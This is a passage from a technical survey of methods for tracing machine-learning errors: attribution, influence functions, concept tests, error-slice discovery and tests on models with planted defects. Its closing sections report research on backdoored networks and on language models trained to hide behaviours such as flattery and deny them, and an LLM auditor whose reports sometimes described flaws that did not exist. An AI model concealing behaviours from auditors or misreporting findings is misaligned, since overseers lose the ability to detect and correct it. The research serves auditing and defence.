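over candidate inputs x′. The target output is y′, and d measures the distance from the original. A program solves this repeatedly with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. For data in tables, the paper suggests adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies. This favours answers that change only a few features.

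A counterfactual explanation needs no baseline. Without the tag, the toy classifier's output falls to 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. Without the lesion, the output is 0.7, still above the threshold. The counterfactual is therefore the same film without the tag, which identifies the tag as the shortcut.

A counterfactual is less reliable as evidence that a feature did not matter. If the threshold were 0.8, removing either the lesion or the tag would change the diagnosis. The two changes would be equally small, so a program that returned only one might never mention the tag. In the paper's test on law school data, a network predicted students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The same network scored everyone, but some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while none for white students did.

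The smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's answer is often noise that people can't see. Researchers call this an *adversarial perturbation* and use the same kind of search to fool classifiers. This noise may reveal little about the role of tags or lesions, so a useful search must be limited to changes that could occur in a real film.

### The impossibility theorems

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a score doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Suppose the tag's brightness can vary from 0 to 1 in two invented models. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.75 as the tag gets brighter. The second model's output rises from 0 to 0.9 at half brightness, then falls to 0.75 at full brightness. If the baseline has no tag but is otherwise identical to the input, any complete method gives the brightest tag a score of 0.75 in both models.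 A slightly fainter tag would lower the first model's output and raise the second's, but the engineer can't tell from the score which model is in use.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear roughly means that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. The theorem requires that the class of possible models be rich enough to include functions that bend like the one above, as neural networks can, and that the question concern the model's behaviour near the input, so that the model remains free to vary elsewhere.

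Now suppose someone sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way, for example whether its output rises with a feature. Whatever rule they use,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of recognizing the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model does not, each calculated for the least favourable model. Flipping a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, so the input scores are no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to finding spurious features and to advising people on how to get a different decision.

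These are worst-case results, so scores may still be informative about a particular network. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They distinguish the two models above because the slope at full brightness is positive in one and negative in the other, but they would help less with a question about a much fainter tag.

Knowing more about the model also makes explanations more informative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some predictions for other inputs that the model's output alone did not. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because a tiny change to the function near that point can produce any slope there and leave the other predictions unchanged. SHAP values are uninformative if the model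 could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree's depth is below some limit or that the slopes can't change quickly. The results cover only tabular data, but they support Rudin's doubts about explaining complicated models.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to learn whether the classifier would still report arthritis without the tag, the engineer can remove the tag and run the model once. The researchers who swapped the side markers on chest X-rays tested a model directly in this way. Harder questions take more runs, which may be practical for a small model but not for a large one.

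Direct queries are stronger evidence than attribution scores when the question is clear. But somebody must first suspect the tag, and attribution may still help people decide what to test.

### Attribution for language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Deleting tokens can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change only because the input is unusual. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that scores predict what happens when someone alters the input in a way the model's training covered.

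*ContextCite* (2024) adapts LIME to find the parts of a prompt, such as sentences from a source document, that led to a statement in the answer. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), ContextCite removes random sets of these parts, measures how likely the model is to still give its original answer, and fits a linear model to the results. A few runs are enough when only a small number of parts matter.

If a wrong answer came from a misleading document in the prompt, scoring each part of the prompt can identify the document. Scoring works less well when the model can answer without the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that removing sentences has a limited effect because models can write plausible text from memory. An error learned in training might therefore leave every sentence in the prompt with a low score.

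Scoring methods also work less well when the evidence is spread across a text. When *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, all the existing ones did much worse on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. Only the paper's own method kept a large lead. In tests on hateful posts, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that integrated gradients often picked out a few toxic keywords and missed words that mattered because of their context.

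Words can also matter in combination, as in "not good". Shapley values split the toy classifier's combined term, 0.1ab, between the lesion and the tag. *SPEX* (2025) scores combinations directly and can handle more than 1,000 features, but it can fail when more than a few combinations matter.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the prompt affects the answer partly through text the model wrote. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through this text. On two datasets, its method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average. The two models tested had only 8 billion parameters each.

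Such scores are hard to test for faithfulness. Some tests use a token's score as the probability of keeping that token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with larger scores then keeps more of the text, which alone can make it look more faithful.

Agreement between methods isn't good evidence either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several methods with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model. Methods that agreed with one another did not necessarily agree with these effects. Attribution was much better than chance at finding emotional wording the researchers had inserted, but it could not locate wording they had deleted. This limitation matters for errors caused by missing information, such as a warning left out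 of a prompt.

### From a score to a cause

None of the formulas above uses the correct answer, so the patient's film would get the same scores if the patient really had arthritis. Attribution therefore describes what the output was sensitive to, relative to a baseline, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether that sensitivity was a mistake. Most radiologists would object to a hospital tag getting a score of 0.75.

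The score does not show why the network learned to use the tag, because attribution analyzes only the finished model, not the training films. It also does not show whether cropping out the tag and retraining would help.

Even the ranking of features may change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulated data in which two correlated features had equal effects on the outcome. Retraining the model reversed their SHAP ranking about half the time.

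An odd score can lead researchers to its cause. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave, and several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores even though they had different neighbours. The cause was not clear from the scores alone, so the researchers examined the network's design. They found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, it treated all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds alike.

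## Tracing errors to training examples, concepts and groups of inputs

Some methods connect an error, such as the knee classifier's mistake on a single film, to training examples, a concept that a person has named, or other inputs on which the model also fails.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a tool from statistics to neural networks. It estimates how the loss on a misread film would change if one training film had counted for slightly more. (The loss measures how wrong the model is, and training tries to lower it.) An engineer could instead remove a film and retrain, but checking 10,000 films this way takes 10,000 training runs. The influence function needs only the model that already exists:

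influence of z = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z_test is the misread film with its correct diagnosis, z is a training film, and L is the loss.

The gradient of the test loss, ∇L(z_test), lists how the loss on the misread film would change if each network weight rose slightly. The gradient of the training loss, ∇L(z), is the same list for the training film and shows which way that film pulls the weights. Films that the network fits badly have large gradients, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving the weights in some direction would spoil the fit to many other films, one film can't shift the model far that way. A positive influence means that giving z more weight increases the test loss. With n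 training films, removing z changes the test loss by about −1/n times its influence.

The arithmetic is simple for a model with a single weight, θ, which is its output for every film with a tag. The loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for arthritis and 0 for a healthy knee. Of 100 tagged training films, 80 show arthritis, so training gives θ = 0.8. The misread film shows a healthy knee, so its gradient is 0.8. An arthritic training film has a gradient of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the Hessian is 1. The training film's influence on the test loss is therefore −0.8 × 1 × (−0.2) = 0.16, and removing it should lower that loss by 0.16/100 = 0.0016. Retraining on the other 99 films gives the same drop, to four decimal places.

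All 80 arthritic films have this same tiny influence, so no single film caused the error. A healthy training film with a tag has an influence of −0.64, so removing one would make the error worse. This suggests that adding more healthy films with tags would help repair the error.

Engineers can use influence functions to trace errors to training examples. These functions work best when a few examples cause the error, such as films with wrong labels. The engineer needs the training data, the network's weights and the correct answer for the failed case. To test whether the films ranked most influential contributed to the error, the engineer can retrain without them and check that the error shrinks more than it does after removing the same number of random films.

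### Why the estimates are shaky for deep networks

On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. But the formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. A deep network's loss has flat directions, so its Hessian has no inverse, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out. Even where an inverse exists, computing it exactly takes work that grows with the cube of the number of weights.

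Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the accuracy of influence estimates on networks small enough for an exact Hessian. For one network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between the estimates and the effects of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, it fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

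Researchers usually make the Hessian invertible by replacing it with a related matrix and adding a small constant to the diagonal. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the score then approximates how the finished model would respond if someone pushed its loss on one example up or down, with a penalty for moving its weights and outputs far from where they are. It does not predict the effect of retraining from scratch. A further shortcut, EK-FAC, handles the matrix one layer at a time, which reduces computation enough that researchers have applied influence functions to language models with 50 billion parameters, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes.

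Better approximations help. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, start from EK-FAC and refine its result over a few hundred more steps. Their estimates had a rank correlation of around 0.5 with the results of retraining in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. On a convolutional network, a common design for images, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

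*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead computes the influence exactly, by working backward through every step of training. In one test, the researchers repeatedly removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model, and predicted how its test losses would change. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while older methods did no better than guessing. The method fixes every random choice in training, such as the order of the examples, so that only the data can change the result. Ordinary retraining adds random variation that no method can trace to the data.

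Tracing each failed case takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. That might be acceptable after a serious accident involving a small model, but not for routine checks or for a large model trained from scratch. The predictions also get worse as more data is removed, and the training procedure must be smooth, so that small changes in an example's weight have steady effects.

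### Tracing what a language model learned

Finding the documents behind an error is a slightly different task from predicting the effect of random removals. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested it by fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion parameters on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact appeared in only one document, the method TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the right documents and EK-FAC recovered 70 percent. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10 percent and EK-FAC 45 percent. TRAK's recovery rate fell almost to zero when some documents copied the question's wording without answering it. BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, did well throughout, though the unusual names in the made-up facts suited it.

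Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The usual loss scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 on the words that state it, so those words contribute little to the gradient. They switched to a loss without this factor and scored each document by its ten strongest tokens. Recovery rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They then tested this approach on a separate collection of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With EK-FAC's ranking, accuracy fell by 30 percent under the old scoring and by 46 percent with both changes, so the new ranking had found more of the documents that accuracy depended on.

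General habits are harder to trace than facts. A post on the Alignment Forum, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes attempts to remove behaviours from the language model OLMo by filtering its training data. For most behaviours, no attribution method worked better than removing documents at random. Removing 10 percent of the documents did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, although under 0.2 percent of documents contained the key words. The post also shows that training on a narrow part of the data can reproduce most of the general assistant-like behaviours. A habit may therefore have many sources, each sufficient to produce it, much as most regions of a chest X-ray were each sufficient to identify the hospital.

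After a round of training on human preferences, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traced this change to training examples using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Filtering out those examples and retraining the model significantly reduced the behaviour.

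### Testing a named concept

An engineer who already suspects the tag can also test that suspicion using the network's internal activity. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this called *testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV. The engineer collects a set of films that show the concept, here a tag, and a set of random films. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough. The engineer runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, v, points toward the concept.

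The next step measures how the output changes along that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

For an input x, f(x) is the layer's activations and h turns them into the network's score for a class, such as arthritis. If S(x) is positive, a small step toward the concept raises that class score. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class for which S(x) is positive.

Because this score counts only signs, it can hide how much a concept matters. Suppose a layer of the toy classifier from the previous section produces exactly a (lesion) and b (tag), and the output is 0.2a + 0.7b + 0.1ab. The slope is 0.2 or 0.3 along the lesion direction and 0.7 or 0.8 along the tag direction. All are positive, so both concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1, even though the tag has a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes of the slopes instead.

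Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. To rule out meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This check removed a result in which "dotted" seemed important for recognizing zebras, but it doesn't remove directions that mix two concepts. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. Likewise, if all the example films with tags came from arthritic patients, the "tag" direction would partly represent arthritis. The engineer should therefore also add and remove tags on real films and see whether the diagnosis changes.

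Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see how much the networks had depended on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at attribution heat maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 percent of the time.

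TCAV can also explain errors that involve no shortcut. One network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often rated mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). TCAV showed that its level 1 score responded to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. A doctor who saw this wanted the network to give those aneurysms less weight. However, someone had to list aneurysms as a concept before TCAV could test for them. TCAV needs access to the network's internals, and it tests only concepts that someone has named and supplied examples of, so it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

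Concept directions can also improve the search for training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the single failed case in the influence calculation with a concept direction, so the ranking depends less on the wording of one example. Simple probes approximate the result about 20 times faster. The researchers used one of these fast methods to rank a dataset by safety, then trained a language model on only the "safest" 5 percent. The model was as capable as one trained on all the data and scored substantially lower on a measure of harmful output.

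### Finding groups of inputs that fail

Sometimes the engineer has neither a suspect concept nor a particular error to explain, only a list of mistakes. Suppose the knee classifier is 95 percent accurate on 10,000 new films but only 60 percent accurate on knees with metal implants, which make up 4 percent of cases:

| Films | Cases | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With implant | 400 | 160 | 60% |
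| Without implant | 9,600 | 340 | 96.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The implant films make up 4 percent of the cases but 32 percent of the errors. Leaving them out would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the problem is hard to see in the average.

If nobody has recorded which patients have implants, the engineer can search for the group. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an *error slice* as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by at least a set amount, and whose members have as much in common as possible. The search needs labelled data that the model did not train on, because a deep network makes few mistakes on its training data. A typical method turns each film into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar films close together, then clusters the errors and looks for words that describe each cluster. Domino, for example,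 uses embeddings that place images and text in the same space, so it can pick the phrases nearest to a cluster.

A search over many small groups will turn up some on which the model did badly only by chance. A model that is 95 percent accurate has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of making four or more errors on ten random cases. Among 500 separate groups of ten, the chance that at least one has four or more errors is about 40 percent. The engineer should therefore test the description on fresh data, for instance by collecting 100 new films with implants before looking at the model's answers. About 40 of the answers should be wrong if the model really fails on this group, and about five if implants make no difference.

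Group discovery can find failures from any source, including distribution shift, as long as the test data contains them. But it shows only where the model fails. The cause might be too few training films with implants, wrong labels or a shortcut, and identifying it requires one of the other methods.

### Clever Hans

If every test film in the knee example had come from the same hospital, clustering errors would have missed the tag, because the classifier would mostly have been right on those films. Researchers found the same problem in a well-known image collection. Being right for the wrong reason is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was picking up his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

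Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, both trained on the 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. Both recognized horses very accurately. The researchers made heat maps with an attribution method that passes the output score backward through a model and divides it among the pixels. For some photographs, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The organizers and participants of the image competition had overlooked the tags for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

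Single heat maps raised the suspicion that the classifier relied on the tag, but they couldn't show how often it did. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore shrank the heat maps for all the horse photographs to the same size and clustered them. They found four strategies, which relied on different parts of the image: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. To confirm the finding, they cut the tag out of horse photographs, which significantly weakened the classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. They also pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the classifier's answer from car to horse.

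The neural network also used a shortcut. Clustering its heat maps for aeroplanes showed that it sometimes relied on the padding that the researchers had added to make the images square. They had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

This approach doesn't need errors or a named concept to start from, so it can find a shortcut while the model still scores well. But it depends on the heat maps, and a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the look of a particular scanner, may not form a recognizable cluster. A person also has to notice that a cluster looks wrong and then edit some images to check.

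### How well automated group discovery works

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four image datasets, each with two failing groups known in advance. In Waterbirds, for example, the groups are land birds photographed on water and water birds photographed on land. The table shows results for a concept-bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the class. *Precision* is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster that belong to the known group, and *purity* is the same share for the whole cluster.

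| Method (precision / purity) | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
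| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

Domino's Waterbirds result shows why both figures matter. The most typical images in a matched cluster mostly belong to a failing group, but on average 83 percent of the cluster's images do not. Someone who looked at ten of the most typical images might describe the group correctly, but the model's accuracy on the full cluster would be a poor estimate of its accuracy on that group. On an ordinary neural network, Domino's purity on Waterbirds was only 5 percent.

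*HiBug2* (2025) responded to studies that found such clusters incoherent. It first labels images with attributes, then groups them by combinations of those attributes. In Konforti and colleagues' test, its groups were purer than Domino's on three of the four datasets, but its precision never exceeded 0.60.

Descriptions can also be wrong even when the cluster is right. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, Domino's keywords included "man". An accurate description may still be incomplete. The bird model classified about 80 percent of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model had wrongly identified as medium-sized, and about 94 percent of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds.

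CB-SLICE has an advantage here because it reads the concepts the model itself uses, but it can't be applied directly to an ordinary network. It also shares TCAV's main limitation, since it needs labels for concepts that cover the failure. It could find the tag in the knee films only if "tag" were among its concepts.

No method in the table can find a group that is missing from the test data. *FailureAtlas* (2025) avoids this limit for text-to-image models by searching for failures with new prompts instead of a fixed dataset. However, the number of possible prompts is vast, and generating images to test each one is slow.

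## Testing explanations on models with planted defects

Researchers can rarely check an explanation of a real error, because the true cause is usually unknown. If a heat map highlights the corner of a knee X-ray, the network may not have used that corner. Researchers can create a case with a known cause by planting a defect. For example, they train a network on X-rays with a fake tag, confirm that it depends on the tag, and see whether an explanation method reveals this. They can use a metric to compare the explanation with the known cause, but they also need to learn whether people who see the explanation stop trusting the model.

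### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut in a network that tells birds from dogs. They pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97 percent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

All 15 attribution methods tested gave weight to the background. The researchers compared each method's map with a reference map that assigns all importance to the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. With a cruder reference map, which marks every part of the background as equally important, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

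The methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training images and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error. This is probably because the network relies on the pixels that show the dog whether it has learned to label the image "dog" or "bird".

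Maps can also look right when the input doesn't belong to the model's task. For pictures of clothing, integrated gradients produced similar-looking maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits (visual similarity 0.69). But the correlation between the two networks' pixel rankings was about zero, so someone judging the maps by eye would overestimate how much they agree.

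The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated how likely they would be to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They rejected the network trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. The shortcut network received median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

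Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on a model's predictions when they know nothing about the task. An engineer who can't read knee X-rays would be in that position, and would have little except the map to judge the model by.

### Resetting the weights

The same study tested whether the maps reveal damage to the model itself. If a software bug overwrites part of a trained network with random numbers, the predictions become useless, so a map that describes the network's computation should change as well. In a *parameter-randomisation check*, the researchers reset the layers of a photograph classifier to random values one after another, starting nearest the output, and compared the new maps with the original.

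Several methods failed this test. Guided backpropagation, which alters the usual gradient calculation to produce cleaner pictures, gave nearly the same map after the researchers reset the higher layers, so its maps can't explain what those layers do. Some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation also failed. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method from that family on the horse photographs, but they confirmed what the maps suggested by editing the images.

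The check can only rule methods out. A map may change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues knew where to look in the birds and dogs experiment. In their 2022 study, the source of the knee example, they examined what happens when the user doesn't know. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They then evaluated attribution, concept tests (TCAV) and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction.

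To confirm that a model depended on a signal, they defined a *spurious score*:

score = P(f(x + signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

Here j is the class that the signal accompanied in training, and x is an input without the signal. For example, if a network classifies 200 untagged knees as healthy and adding a tag changes 180 of those classifications to arthritis, its score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

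Adding a cue is harder in text because it can change the meaning of a sentence. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a check on text classifiers that needs no editing. It uses training examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it, and tests whether the model still predicts the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent.

With a spurious and a normal model in hand, Adebayo and colleagues measured three things:

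- The *known-signal* measure compares the spurious model's map of a tagged film with an ideal map that marks only the tag. It should be high.
- The *cause-for-concern* measure compares the two models' maps of an untagged film. If it is high, the spurious model looks normal to someone who has never seen a tagged film.
- The *false-alarm* measure compares the two models' maps of a tagged film. If it is high, the normal model looks as though it uses the tag. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

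For the tag on knee films, the results were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

The first and last rows use the same ideal map, and their figures are close. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, marked the tag almost as well for a model that did not use the tag (0.48) as for one that relied on it (0.49). Guided backpropagation has the worst false alarms, as one might expect of a method whose maps barely depend on the higher layers. It also has the best known-signal score, so a test without a normal model for comparison would have ranked it first.

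The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.32 to 0.35 means weak similarity, so the two models' maps of untagged films differed. But an engineer with only one model has no normal version to compare it with.

When the researchers tested for each defect by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions ranked more tagged training films near the top for the spurious model, but this helps only someone who already knows to look for tags.

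The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
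| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led people to reject the spurious model. The explanations did make them more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influence functions lowered the normal model's rating just as much. The methods are more useful when people already suspect a defect. Even among those who were warned, though, only people using TCAV rejected the spurious model, and this result applies to visible signals.

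### How people found real shortcuts

Ribeiro and colleagues knew that their network recognized wolves by the snow behind them before LIME showed it, because they had deliberately trained the network to be bad. This well-known case, which Adebayo and colleagues mention, is therefore limited evidence that these tools can find real shortcuts.

The horse photographs are a better counterexample, because Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tags without being told to look for them. But the tags were easy to find, since they were visible, compact and common, and anyone can see that a highlighted corner is not a horse. The researchers also had a second model's maps for comparison. Even so, they missed the aeroplane padding until they clustered the maps.

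The knee engineer would have some of these advantages. The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the user sees only untagged films, but every film at this hospital has the tag, so a good map might well highlight it. Since maps also highlight tags that a model ignores, the engineer should treat a highlighted tag as a reason to remove it and run the model again. The results for the blur suggest that a scanner difference would be harder to notice.

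### Later tests of explanations and auditors

In later tests where the answer was known, some attribution methods did better. Many earlier tests of faithfulness deleted the features that a map ranked highest and measured how far the model's score fell. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. In one example, a network predicted with certainty that a piece of code had a security flaw. Deleting the 20 percent of words ranked highest by either of two attribution methods lowered the score by about 72 points, but deleting a random 20 percent lowered it by 88.

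He and colleagues instead trained a network to have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it produce an answer of the attacker's choice. They saved copies of the network as it learned the trigger and checked whether the maps covered more of the trigger as its effect grew. In one example, the correlation between coverage and effect was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME. Some methods, including integrated gradients, could handle complex data in these tests, although deletion tests had suggested that none could.

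A faithful explanation still has to help the person reading it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people tried to predict classifiers' answers, including those of a deliberately biased husky and wolf classifier. People predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment that varied the amount of persuasive padding in an explanation and found that padding can lead people to support a biased model. A safety case therefore can't count users' confidence in an explanation as evidence that the model is sound.

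The auditor can also be a language model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated one patient group's odds of death or disability by about 63 percent. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. GPT-6 Astra could only send the models invented patients and read the predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those.

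The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of these described something real but tiny, but 15 percent of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Even on the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw, so the auditor had a warning, as some of the participants did. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for those three kinds, and it found all 24 flaws.

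### Language models with hidden behaviours

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same design to language models, with a hidden behaviour in place of a tag. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

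By chatting alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools did not look inside the model. They used another language model to write many varied prompts, and the most successful, which had the target continue pieces of raw text, reached 58.0 percent. The table shows the average effect of five tools that read or alter the target's internal activity:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Chat only | With internal tools |
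|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | | 3.5 points lower than chat only |
| Example conversations | Stronger | | 3.8 points lower than chat only |

The internal tools therefore helped on the easiest targets and slightly hurt on the hardest. Results also differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. On one version of a model that was hostile to AI regulation, chatting succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into features that people can label, raised this to 8. Another internal tool reached 14, and two of the prompting tools each reached 15.

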